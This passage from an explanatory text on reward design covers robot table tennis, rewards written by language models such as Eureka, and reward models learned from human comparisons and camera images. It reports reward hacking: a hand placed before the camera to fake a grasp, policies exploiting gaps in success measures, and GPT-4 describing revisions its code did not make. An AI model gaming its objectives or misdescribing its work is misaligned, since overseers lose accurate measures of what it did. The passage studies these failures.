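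- **Conditional Pose State (CPS):** 1 − d_F, where d_F is the smallest distance between the arm's joint angles and the forehand pose at any time in the episode.
- **Dense Conditional Pose State (DCPS):** the CPS reward for the forehand pose minus the same quantity for the backhand pose, which simplifies to w(d_B − d_F). The weight w is smaller for balls near the centre, where either stroke may be suitable.
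- **Conditional Pose Timesteps (CPT):** w(t_F − t_B), where t_F and t_B are the shares of time before contact that the arm spends in a forehand or backhand position. Only two joints, numbered 1 and 4, determine the position.

Gao and colleagues trained a policy with each reward for 15,000 updates.

| Pose reward | Overall success | Forehand side | Backhand side | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 23.6% | 0.8% | Forehand only |
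| CPS | 17.7% | 28.4% | 6.3% | Forehand only |
| DCPS | 2.3% | 1.4% | 3.3% | Both strokes |
| CPT | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.4% | Both strokes |

CPS failed because the policy could still gain more by improving its forehand at the expense of its backhand. To see why DCPS gives a stronger incentive, we can ignore the weight w, assume half the balls go to each side, and call the distance between the two reference poses D.

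Under CPS, an arm that always holds the forehand pose earns 1 for a forehand ball and 1 − D for a backhand ball, an average of 1 − D/2. Using the right pose each time earns 1, so learning the second stroke raises the average reward by D/2. Under DCPS, the forehand-only arm earns D for a forehand ball and −D for a backhand ball, an average of zero. Using the right pose each time earns D, so learning the second stroke raises the average reward by D, twice as much as under CPS.

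DCPS also closes a loophole in CPS. CPS is based on the arm's closest approach to the right pose, so an arm that swept through both poses on every ball would earn the full reward without choosing between them. Under DCPS, the sweep would earn nothing because the arm's closest distances to the two poses would cancel.

A designer choosing by success rate at this stage would have made the wrong choice. CPS had the highest overall success rate and DCPS one of the lowest, but the policy trained with DCPS already used both strokes and hit more than 80 per cent of balls on each side. It still had to learn to land them, whereas the CPS policy hit only 32 per cent of balls on the backhand side and would have had to learn a new stroke.

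### The arm that moved its shoulder

Policies that used both strokes often stopped improving. The landing reward was the same for a ball that narrowly missed the table as for one that flew far away, so small improvements earned nothing. Gao and colleagues therefore added a distance-to-table reward:

max(1 − d, −2)

where d is the smallest distance in metres between the returned ball and the opponent's side of the table. A ball that comes within 20 cm earns 0.8, and one that never comes closer than 1 m earns nothing. The lower limit of −2 keeps a wild shot from dominating the total.

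The new reward gave useful feedback on near misses but upset the balance with the pose reward. When Gao and colleagues added it to a policy that already played both strokes under DCPS, the policy collapsed into a single strange style. The arm took a backhand pose for every ball and then moved joint 3, its "shoulder", to reduce the penalties.

The formula suggests that this worked because DCPS measures the distance to each reference pose across all the joints, so moving one joint towards the forehand pose reduces the penalty for a forehand ball even if the rest of the arm stays in the backhand pose. Only the closest moment counts, so a brief movement may be enough. The designers wanted the robot to choose a stroke, but they rewarded similar joint angles, and the policy learned to bring the angles closer to the reference without changing the stroke.

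Doubling the landing reward by adding a bonus of 1 on top of DCPS, a seemingly simpler way to encourage success, also made two-sided play collapse. Both additions raised the reward for returning the ball with whichever stroke the robot already played best, leaving the pose reward too weak to keep the other stroke in use.

Adding the distance-to-table reward from the start did not work either. With DCPS, it raised overall success to 11.3 per cent, from 2.3 per cent with DCPS alone. But the robot lost its two-sided style, and it returned 18.9 per cent of forehand balls but only 2.7 per cent of backhand balls.

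### The order that worked

Gao and colleagues solved the problem by changing the rewards and the balls in stages, a method called curriculum learning.

1. Train on the whole table with the penalties and DCPS until the robot uses both strokes. This took about 15,000 updates.
2. Add the distance-to-table reward, replace DCPS with CPT, and throw balls only to the outer parts of the table, 50 to 70 cm from the centre line.
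3. Move the inner edge of these areas to 30 cm from the centre line, then to 10 cm, and finally use the whole table.

CPT is less prescriptive than the previous pose reward because it lets the arm depart from the reference pose to improve a shot, as long as joints 1 and 4 stay on the correct side. Moving joint 3 alone would also no longer earn any reward, which may be another reason CPT worked better at this stage.

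The outer balls make the choice of stroke clear. A ball in the centre suits either stroke, and the robot had the most trouble learning a two-sided style there. Restricting training to the outer balls would not have been enough by itself. When Gao and colleagues did so from the beginning without a pose reward, the robot hit 74 per cent of balls on the forehand side and none on the backhand side.

The final policy returned 80 per cent of balls from the whole table, with 78 per cent on the forehand side and 81 per cent on the backhand side. The fixed rule with two separate policies returned 94 per cent. Gao and colleagues argue that such rules won't extend to more complex styles, which may not divide into separate strokes. Judging by their results, though, the rule is the better choice for a robot that needs only two strokes.

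Such frequent changes to a reward are easier if the software is designed to allow them. In *Robotic Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abelian and colleagues (2023) described the Google group's later physical robot, for which they put the reward terms and their weights in a configuration file that researchers could edit without rewriting the program. They used a safety simulator, rather than relying on penalties, to prevent collisions on the physical robot. The simulator checked each command and changed it if the arm was about to hit anything but the ball.

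### Two strokes with the same landing point

Rewarding landing accuracy alone can also fail to determine which stroke the robot should use. In *Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Table Tennis*, Tebbe, Krauch and colleagues (2020) taught a physical KUKA arm to return balls to a chosen point. Two settings of one racket angle could land the ball at the same point, one with a low return and the other with a high return that the opponent could easily smash.

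A reward based only on landing distance would score both shots equally. They therefore added a penalty for height:

r = −|g_d − g_a| − 0.07h

where g_d is the desired landing point, g_a is the actual one and h is the ball's height halfway to the goal. Tebbe and colleagues chose the weight of 0.07 by testing in simulation.

If the distances and the height are in the same units, an extra metre of height lowers the reward as much as 7 cm of landing error. This penalty is enough to decide between two equally accurate shots, but the robot would still play a ball 1 m higher if that brought the landing point 10 cm closer to the target. Whether this is a flaw depends on the opponent, since accuracy may matter more with a practice partner and avoiding a smash may matter more against a competitor.

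The network predicts the ball's landing point and height, and the program calculates the reward from those predictions. This makes the reward easier to inspect than if the network predicted it directly, because an engineer can see whether a low predicted reward comes from poor aim or a high ball.

The robot learned from scratch in 200 balls per exercise. On simple serves, its average landing error over the last 50 balls was 13.6 cm. Repeating one fixed stroke against a ball machine produced an average scatter of 12.4 cm, so better aim could have reduced the error only slightly. In the hardest exercise, where robot and human each alternated between the two sides of the table, the error was 39.3 cm.

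Later designs often reward a particular height instead of penalising all height, since a ball that is too low hits the net. *Towards Professional Tennis Styles for Humanoid Robots with Adaptive Motion Planning* (2026) describes a landing reward that combines the predicted landing point with the highest point of the ball's flight.

### Rewarding the predicted landing

In simulation, the program can calculate the landing point as soon as the ball leaves the racket and reward the stroke immediately. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *PACE* to train a Booster T1, a humanoid robot 1.2 m tall that has to step into position as well as swing.

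Before contact, reward terms increase as the paddle approaches the point where the ball will be highest after its bounce, and as the robot's body approaches a place from which the arm can reach that point. These terms stop increasing once the robot is close enough, and they switch off near the end of the ball's flight, so the policy can use a better hitting point than the one the designers calculated.

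At contact, the program predicts where the ball will land and how high it will be as it crosses the net. It penalises the distance from a desired landing point and rewards clearing the net by a set margin. A ball predicted to land 20 cm beyond the table therefore scores better than one predicted to land 1 m beyond it, though both are failures.

When Hu and colleagues replaced these return rewards with a reward only for a successful return, the policy never learned the right racket speed and angle. The predicted reward comes earlier and also distinguishes small misses from large ones, so the comparison does not establish how much each difference contributed. Gao and colleagues' arm learned from a landing reward that had neither advantage, but it moved on rails and did not need to balance. The delay also made no difference to its training by evolutionary search, which scores whole episodes.

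In simulation, the humanoid hit 97.6 per cent of a mixture of short and long serves and returned 94.1 per cent. On the physical robot, it hit 29 of 31 balls but returned only 19. About two thirds of its hits were successful returns, compared with 96 per cent in simulation, so most of the drop in returns came from poor hits rather than missed balls. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the simulated and physical robots, particularly in the ankles, where a small error becomes a large one at the paddle. Changing the reward weights would be unlikely to fix this mismatch between the simulator and the robot.

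When a reward is based on where the ball is predicted to land, errors in the prediction make the reward inaccurate. For example, if the calculation leaves out air resistance, the robot can earn full reward for a stroke that would fall short on a real table. Hu and colleagues measured 22 real ball flights to add air resistance to their simulator, though they assumed almost no spin. Measuring success by where the ball actually lands would reveal errors in the prediction.

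The reward can also change automatically as the robot improves. *Biologically Inspired Event-Based Perception and Sample-Efficient Learning for High-Speed Table Tennis Robots* (2026) describes a reward that first emphasises returning the ball and gradually shifts towards landing accuracy. Failed returns receive different feedback depending on whether the ball hits the robot's own side, the net or nothing.

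### The winning reward in MyoChallenge 2025

*MyoChallenge 2025* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with a harder control problem, in which a simulated human arm and torso with 273 muscles had to hold a paddle and return a ball. The organisers' example policy succeeded about 2 per cent of the time.

The winning team, ActingAI, began with a planner that calculates where the paddle should meet the ball, and at what angle and speed. The policy then learns to carry out the plan. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diff-Muscle* that the policy chooses joint positions, which a separate controller translates into muscle signals. This leaves the policy fewer actions to explore.

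Each term in the team's reward has a value between 0 and 1, multiplied by its weight.

| What the robot earns reward for | Weight | When |
|---|---|---|
| Steady paddle position, steady paddle angle, closed fingers | 1 each | Throughout |
| Paddle near the planned hitting point | 5 | Before contact |
| Paddle at the planned angle | 5 | Before contact |
| Paddle at the planned velocity | 50 | At the planned hitting time |
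| Hitting the ball | 100 | On contact |
| Predicted landing on the opponent's side | 100 | After contact |
| Predicted landing near the centre of that side | 100 | After contact, if the ball should land there |

Before contact, the robot can earn a reward of up to 10 per step for following the plan, so 35 steps of perfect tracking earn as much as a perfect hit and return. In the brick-stacking task, a reward of this kind gave the robot an incentive to hold the brick and wait. Here the tracking rewards stop at the planned hitting time whether or not the robot hits the ball, so waiting earns nothing extra.

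The landing reward depends only weakly on accuracy. Its last term is exp(−0.5d), where d is the distance in metres from the centre of the opponent's side. A ball that lands in the corner, about 1 m away, still earns 60 of the possible 100 for accuracy, plus the full 100 for landing on the table. The robot therefore gains far more by getting the ball onto the table than by improving its aim, which suits a competition that counted successful returns.

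ActingAI returned every ball in the first phase and 64 per cent in the second. Its reward for predicted landings may not explain its win. BioSyn, the second-placed team, listed no landing term among the main parts of its reward and returned 60 per cent. With 100 test balls per team, a difference of four could easily be due to chance. BioSyn also used a planner, so a paddle that followed the plan would already tend to send the ball to the right place.

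However, following a plan does not guarantee a return. The third-placed team, LNSGroup, found that rewards for tracking a target could produce contact without valid returns. As with Gao and colleagues' forehand-only policy, the hit rate could be high even when some strokes sent the ball to the wrong place.

The change between phases also showed how much success depends on the balls in the test. In the first phase, every ball had the same initial velocity and almost the same starting position. In the second, balls arrived at different speeds across the whole side of the table, and the paddle's mass and the ball's friction also varied. The success rate of one team, CIAO Group, fell from 96 per cent to 1 per cent.

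During training, BioSyn tested its policy on different parts of the table and sent more balls to where it performed worst. LNSGroup, like Gao and colleagues before it, got better results from separate forehand and backhand policies. Its attempts to train one policy for both strokes remained unreliable, so it used a classifier to estimate which of the two policies was more likely to succeed with each ball.

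The organisers ranked teams by successful returns and used muscle effort only to separate teams within 10 percentage points of each other. LNSGroup returned 61 per cent of balls, one percentage point more than BioSyn, but ranked below it because it used more than six times as much effort. A team could not make up for returning far fewer balls by using less effort, as it could have if the organisers had added the two scores together.

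### Rewards for different kinds of shot

Sony AI's robot Ace plays against opponents who try to make it miss. Peter Dürr and colleagues described the system, which combines a network of high-speed cameras with an eight-jointed arm, in *Nature* in April 2026. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) reports that Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who had each played for at least ten years, but lost both its matches against professionals.

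For rallies, Dürr and colleagues divided the reward according to what happened to the ball:

- **Miss:** Ace earns more if the racket came closer to the ball.
- **Hit without a return:** Ace earns more if the ball came closer to the table, and less if the racket was rotating fast at contact.
- **Return:** Ace earns a fixed reward, with the same penalty for racket rotation and further rewards for the quality of the shot.

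The rewards for quality include terms for the ball's speed and spin when it lands, its height over the net and its distance from a chosen landing position. These can conflict. A slow shot with heavy backspin may be useful in a match, but a reward for speed would discourage it. Dürr and colleagues therefore let the weights vary. The policy receives one weight for spin, between −1 for backspin and 1 for topspin, and another for how much the landing position matters.

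When the spin weight is set for topspin, the reward depends on speed but not on height over the net. As the weight moves towards backspin, speed counts less and height counts more. Training uses many combinations of weights, so the policy learns a range of shots instead of one compromise. In the matches against elite players, requests for strong topspin or strong backspin mostly produced that type of spin.

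Ace used several policies with different rewards. One earned extra reward for a margin of safety, based on how much the ball's upward or downward angle could change before it touched the net or missed the table. If only successful returns were rewarded, a shot that barely cleared the net would earn as much as a safe one, although it would be more likely to fail on a physical robot.

Ace had improved further by the time the paper appeared. According to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), it won matches against seven of eight professionals between February and April 2026, including Miyuu Kihara, then ranked 26th in the world in women's singles. A single policy now produced nine kinds of shot by combining three directions with three types of spin.

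Faster opponents gave Ace less time to react, so Sony AI added a reward for anticipation. The reward depends on how freely the arm can move when it hits the ball. It rises with the time between the ball's bounce and the hit, and falls with the distance the robot's base moves in that time. Ace therefore gets a higher reward for moving into position before the bounce than for rushing there afterwards.

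On its own, this term would also favour late hits, because a longer wait after the bounce earns more reward. The rewards for returning the ball and hitting it fast may limit this, but a designer would still want to check whether the time between bounce and hit grew during training.

Miu Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist who lost to Ace, noticed the kind of movement the new term rewards: "It moves ahead quickly, stops, and then hits." Hirano found this hard to anticipate, because players who hit while still moving reveal more about where the ball will go. Sony AI also enlarged the networks, improved the simulator, fitted stronger motors and trained on shots from professionals, so the match results can't show how much the new reward contributed.

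## Rewards written by language models

The table tennis researchers rewrote their rewards many times by hand, training a new policy for each version. A language model, a neural network trained on text, can write program code, so it can both write and rewrite rewards. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks. GPT-4 is long out of date, but researchers still build on Eureka's loop and use it as a baseline.

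### How Eureka searches for a reward

GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines the available measurements, such as joint angles and object positions. It gets no existing reward and no hints about the particular task. The search then has five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, each of which also reports its terms separately.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains one policy on each reward.
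3. A success measure from the benchmark scores the policies, and the reward behind the best policy wins the round.
4. GPT-4 receives the winning code and a summary of its training run, with the value of every term and of the success measure at about ten points.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 new versions of the winner, and the loop repeats.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, so they chose the final reward from up to 400 candidates. Each search took less than a day on eight A100 graphics processors.

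The prompt includes advice on reading the summary. GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero. It should rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly changes during training, and shrink any term much larger than the others. In one search for a humanoid running reward, the speed term climbed to 204 while the posture term stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 rescaled both and added a penalty for effort, and the success measure rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

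### Results against human-written rewards

Nine of the tasks came from the Isaac Gym simulator and included balancing a pole, running and opening a cabinet. The other 20 used a pair of simulated Shadow Hands for jobs such as throwing an object from one hand to the other or unscrewing a bottle cap. The benchmarks' designers had already written rewards for all 29.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83 per cent of tasks. This figure seems to include ties, because their more detailed results show that Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 hand tasks, which is 24 of 29. The average improvement was 52 per cent, with scores capped at three times the human level so that a few large wins would not dominate the average.

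The learning algorithm's settings had been chosen to suit the human rewards, but Eureka had the advantage of selecting its rewards with the same measure later used to compare the two sets. Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward, which reduces the effect of a lucky training run but does not remove any advantage Eureka gained from a flaw in the measure.

When GPT-4 received only the success measure, without the term-by-term summary, Eureka's average score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6 per cent, and the loss was greater for robots with more joints. A success score alone can show that a reward failed, but not which term to change. Writing 32 rewards at once also gave worse results than writing two rounds of 16, so the gains from revision did not come only from having more candidates.

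### What the curve of one term can show

In one of the hand tasks, the robot has to hold a kettle in one hand and a bucket in the other, then pour. The human-written reward was

1 + spout term − right-hand distance − left-hand distance

Each hand distance is the sum of the distances from five fingertips to the handle. The spout term is 0.5 minus twice the distance from spout to bucket, but it applies only when both hand distances are below 0.7. The training summary included these values:

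| Quantity | First reading | Second reading | Last reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand distance | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Left-hand distance | 1.47 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Spout term | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Success | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The hands moved closer to the handles, which raised the reward by 1.13, but success stayed at zero, apparently because of the reward's spout term. The left-hand distance settled above 0.7, so this term was probably off most of the time. The term is also negative whenever the spout is more than 25 cm from the bucket. With the spout 40 cm away, a robot that completed its grip would immediately lose 0.3, so the reward discouraged completing the grip, which was the next step of the task.

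GPT-4 changed the spout term to 1 minus twice the distance, multiplied it by 5 and greatly reduced the influence of the hand distances. With these changes, completing the grip at 40 cm added 1.0 to the reward. The success rate was 11 per cent with the human reward and 91 per cent with the revision. In its accompanying text, GPT-4 wrote that the spout term was small, but not that it could penalise a good grip.

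In a throwing task, the object's average distance from its goal fell steadily from 0.41 to 0.21, while the success rate rose to 25 per cent and then dropped to 3 per cent. As in the box-pushing example, a policy can reduce the average distance while succeeding less often. GPT-4 wrote that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation, but its code halved the rotation coefficient, from 0.2 to 0.1, and made the distance term steeper. The success rate still rose from 33 to 64 per cent. The explanation given for a revision is therefore an unreliable guide to its effect.

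A reward term that stays flat is not always faulty. When a single hand had to turn an object to one target orientation after another, the rotation term stayed near 0.3 from the second reading onwards, yet the number of consecutive successes rose from 0.83 to 8.83. The term probably stayed flat because the object was always on its way to a new target, however quickly it had reached the last one.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is a sign of hacking when the training reward rises but measures of the real task do not. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an automatic check for small grid worlds in which an agent must, for example, find a key and unlock a door. The check raises a warning if the average reward is above 0.5 while success is below 20 per cent. It gave false alarms on running tasks, which have no clear point of success.

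### What selects the winning reward

Eureka keeps whichever reward scores best on the success measure, so any error in the measure carries over into the result. The kettle task, for example, is described as pouring water, which the simulator represents with small balls, but the success measure checks only whether the spout is within 5 cm of the bucket. A robot that held the kettle upright beside the bucket would count as successful. The 91 per cent is therefore how often the robot brought the spout to the bucket, whether or not it poured anything.

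Other measures in Ma and colleagues' list have similar gaps:

- In the throwing task, the human reward also paid for matching a target orientation, but the success measure checks only position. GPT-4's revision weakened the orientation term, and the measure could not detect any harm this did.
- In a task with two blocks, pushing only the left block to its goal earns half a point, while pushing only the right one earns nothing.
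- The description of one door task asks the robot to close an open door, but the measure appears to require an open one. GPT-4 works from the description, but the measure decides which of its rewards survives.

None of the 20 measures for the hand tasks includes force, speed or smoothness. A policy that crushes the object or jerks it into place can therefore score as well as a gentle one, unless GPT-4 happens to add a suitable penalty and writes it correctly.

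It did not always do so. In the task of turning an object with one hand, GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. When the object's rotation speed ω exceeds 5, the code subtracts

exp(−10(ω − 5))

The penalty is almost 1 for an object spinning just above the threshold but only 0.007 at a speed of 5.5, so it has almost no effect on objects that spin much faster than the limit. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, so the feedback loop gave GPT-4 no reason to correct the penalty. A designer could not have relied on it to protect a fragile object.

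Testing more rewards raises the chance of selecting one that exploits a gap in the measure. Suppose one reward in 100 leads to a policy that exploits the gap and outscores every policy that does the task as intended. A designer who tries one reward has a 1 per cent chance of choosing such a reward. With 400 independent rewards, the chance of including at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 98 per cent, and the search would then select it. Eureka's rewards are not independent, because each round builds on the last winner, but building on a winner that exploits the gap could also spread the exploit to later rewards.

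### Corrections from people watching the robot

The success measure for the running humanoid was forward speed, which does not distinguish running from other ways of moving fast. Ma and colleagues therefore tried replacing the training summary with comments from a person who had watched the learned behaviour. In each round, GPT-4 wrote one reward.

The first policy moved forward in squat jumps. When the person asked for running, the next policy alternated its legs but kept its torso low, like a duck walk. The version after that hopped on one foot. When GPT-4 revised the reward to correct the hopping, it left out the earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask for it back. Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students videos of the final policy and of the best policy from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the final policy, which was trained with human comments, though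 it ran a little slower.

The published code also contains an error that would be hard to find by watching the robot. GPT-4 had added a penalty for lifting both feet off the ground, but it reads the wrong two entries in the robot's list of measurements. According to the observation code in the same paper, those entries hold joint forces, and the foot sensors come later in the list. The penalty probably had no useful effect, which may be one reason the robot learned to hop. A term-by-term summary might have exposed the error, but the human comments had replaced that summary.

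*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) made human comments a regular part of the method. GPT-4 writes a reward, a policy trains on it, and a person who sees only a video of the policy and its learning curve says what to change. Even without comments, the generated rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

Comments helped to clarify an instruction in one task and improve the rewards in another. A four-legged robot told to lie down did so the wrong way up because the instruction had not specified an orientation, and one comment about its torso fixed this. In a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero with the first rewards to almost 100 per cent. The improvement was much smaller when GPT-4 had not seen an example reward from another task. The researchers gave the comments themselves, so people without their experience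 might get weaker results.

Xie and colleagues also read the generated code and found that, in a door-opening task, the generated reward led to better learning than the expert's partly because it left out the last stage, holding the door steady. This made the task easier to learn. Whether it counts as an improvement depends on whether the designer needed the door to stay still.

### Judging the videos automatically

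People cannot watch hundreds of policies per task, so recent systems use a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to evaluate them. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to divide an instruction into subtasks and write rewards for them. GPT-5 then scores videos of each policy on every subtask, and the system selects the reward with the highest average score instead of using the success measure.

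They compared their system, RDA, with human rewards and a version of Eureka that also used GPT-5. In the table, alignment is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the videos matched the instruction.

| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, shaped | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above RDA |
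| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the 12 tabletop tasks, Eureka came close to RDA without using any videos. The difference was much larger on four longer tasks for a humanoid. In one, the humanoid was told to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. Eureka's policy threw the package there instead. This met the success measure, which depended on where the package ended up.

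RDA's own search began with a similar problem. An early policy succeeded every time but had an alignment score of only 0.30, because the robot pushed the package with its torso. GPT-5 then multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by the contact value of whichever hand had less contact. As with Meta-World's V2 rewards, the robot could not make up for failing one condition by doing well on another, so moving the package forward could not compensate for having a hand off it. Alignment rose to 0.68 with this and later revisions.

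The alignment scores may favour RDA if the vision-language model that selected its rewards and the one that rated the results make similar mistakes. Both models came from the same company. Eureka's loop received no video scores to optimise.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how such ratings can go wrong. Its system records every reward it has tried, along with a video model's comments, and can return to an earlier version when a revision fails. The paper compares the system with five other methods on walking and running tasks, using both video ratings out of 5 and simulator measurements.

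Video ratings barely separated some policies whose measured scores differed widely. For a robot dog asked to trot, one method's policy had a video rating of 4.61 and ROOT's had 4.67, but their measured scores were 9.8 and 86.8 per cent. The measured score multiplies survival, speed control, foot coordination and smoothness, so a single serious fault can make it very low. On a task that asked a simulated runner to go as fast as possible, the policies from two other methods both had a video rating of 4.11, although one policy's score for speed and survival was about four times the other's.

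A video model may detect a thrown package but miss a difference in speed or footfall that the simulator can measure exactly. A speed measure, however, would not have exposed the squat jumps, so it is more useful to combine the two kinds of check than to replace one with the other. People comparing videos preferred ROOT's policies in 51 to 63 per cent of pairs, a fairly modest advantage.

### More candidates and a better measure

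Automation is most useful when the quality of generated rewards varies widely. In one of Wang and colleagues' key-and-door tasks, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between rewards from the same language model, but only 0.3 points between training runs. The first reward might solve the task or be almost useless, so trying several makes a large difference. In two of Lee and colleagues' robot tasks, increasing the number of candidates per round from one to eight raised success from 20 to 100 per cent.

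The benefit of revision is less clear. Wang and colleagues' revised rewards reached 97.6 per cent success on that key-and-door task, against 2.3 per cent with no shaping, but the revision prompt also warned the language model about common mistakes. When the first attempt received the same warnings, revision showed no statistically reliable benefit in any of six comparisons, which covered three language models and two tasks. Using the same training budget for a population of rewards was also competitive with revision. Eureka benefited from a second round, but its robot tasks were harder and its feedback included every reward term.

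Testing more candidate rewards also requires more training. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids reinforcement learning by having the language model rewrite the robot's control code after each trial, but this method performs less well on tasks that benefit from extensive training. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that rewards for a whole task become so complex that they often need human feedback or a long search, and proposes generating simpler rewards for short subtasks.

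The main objection to automating reward design is that it moves the specification problem into the success measure. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Eureka needs a measure that people can easily define, and that "running in a stable gait" is hard to express mathematically. A person who tunes a reward by its success rate also depends on the success measure, but usually tries far fewer rewards and often watches the robot.

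Moving the problem still has some value, because a success measure is often easier to write than a reward. It only has to recognise a finished task, whereas a reward also has to guide a robot that has not yet found the solution. For the kettle, the measure could count the balls in the bucket. That count would be too sparse for a training reward but much better for choosing between trained policies.

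The designer can also test the measure before the search by scripting behaviour that should fail. In the kettle task, the script would hold the kettle upright with its spout beside the bucket. If the measure counts this as a success, the designer can correct the measure after one simulated episode, before training 400 policies.

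## Rewards computed from camera images

Eureka's reward code could read object positions directly from the simulator. A physical robot usually has only cameras, and tasks such as folding a towel are hard to describe in coordinates. Many researchers therefore use a reward model, a neural network trained to output rewards, here from images. Designers don't have to write the reward terms, but they can't read them either, so they have to look for flaws by checking which behaviours the model scores highly.

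### A hand between the camera and the object

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known failure of a learned reward. The researchers trained agents in simulation without a written reward. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers fitted a neural network reward function to these choices and trained the policy on that reward. The person then compared clips of the new behaviour.

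If the network's rewards add up to R₁ over one clip and R₂ over the other, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Totals of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 73 per cent. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Learning a reward from human comparisons suits behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to describe. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting flip was less elegant.

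In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. OpenAI describes the case in a few sentences and an animation but doesn't say how often it happened.

The evaluators themselves mistook the hovering hand for a grasp, so a network that predicted their choices more accurately would not have prevented this failure. The picture lacked the information they needed, so the researchers had to change it. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish such errors in the feedback from cases where the reward model generalises poorly. More feedback can correct poor generalisation, and Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses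 in the learned reward.

### Scoring a video against an instruction

Current reward models can score tasks they have received no feedback on. Developers fine-tune a vision-language model on robot videos, each paired with an instruction and some indication of how well the robot carried it out.

Most large collections of robot videos contain few failures, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn what deserves a low score. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures from videos of successes in two ways. The first was to keep the video but change its instruction. For instance, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and no success if it is to clean the pot. The second was to cut the video short, so that the robot seemed to stop before finishing. The trained model scores the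 video of a whole episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

On 2,831 test videos with scores checked by people, the larger RoboReward model had an average error of 0.67 points, the lowest of 22 models. The smaller model's error was 0.85, or 1.45 when trained without artificial failures. Lee and colleagues then trained a physical arm on two tasks, using different sources of reward. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

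| Reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person judging each episode | 75% | 90% |

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) also used comparisons between videos, but generated them without asking people. For each frame of a video, the model estimates the robot's progress, from 0 to 1, and the probability that it has succeeded. Given two videos, it also predicts which one carries out the instruction better. This lets it learn from failed attempts that nobody has scored, because each can be compared with a successful attempt at the same task, which is known to be better. Liang and colleagues also paired videos with instructions for other tasks, for which the correct progress was zero, and played parts of videos backwards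 to imitate a robot undoing its work.

The comparisons helped the model rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, it scored 0.31 when trained only on progress, 0.54 when comparisons were added and 0.64 when failed attempts were added too.

On a physical arm, up to 45 minutes of training with Robometer raised success on one task from 20 to 85 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the smaller RoboReward model. Liang and colleagues say RoboReward did worse because it often gave its maximum score when the robot did something unrelated to the instruction, such as picking up the wrong object. This ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake.

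### Why standing still can pay

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows why rewarding a robot for every increase in a model's estimate of its progress can teach it to stop just short of the goal.

Let Φ(s) be the estimated progress in state s, so that the reward for moving to state s′ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final progress minus the initial progress. With discounting, each state along the way affects the return twice. Reaching state s_t adds γᵗ⁻¹Φ(s_t), and the next step subtracts γᵗΦ(s_t). The amount subtracted is slightly smaller, so a little is left over for every step. For a task that never ends, the total is

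return = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The robot therefore maximises its return by reaching states with high estimated progress and staying there. Completing the task increases the return only by raising the estimate a little further.

Suppose a robot holds a plug just outside a socket, with an estimated progress of 0.9. Pushing the plug in would earn another 0.1, while dropping it and falling to 0.2 would lose 0.7. Standing still earns zero. If the robot cannot recover a dropped plug, trying to insert it is worthwhile only when it succeeds more than 87.5 per cent of the time.

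Tan and colleagues instead use potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged, with estimated progress as the potential. They add a reward of 1 for completing the task:

r = completion reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

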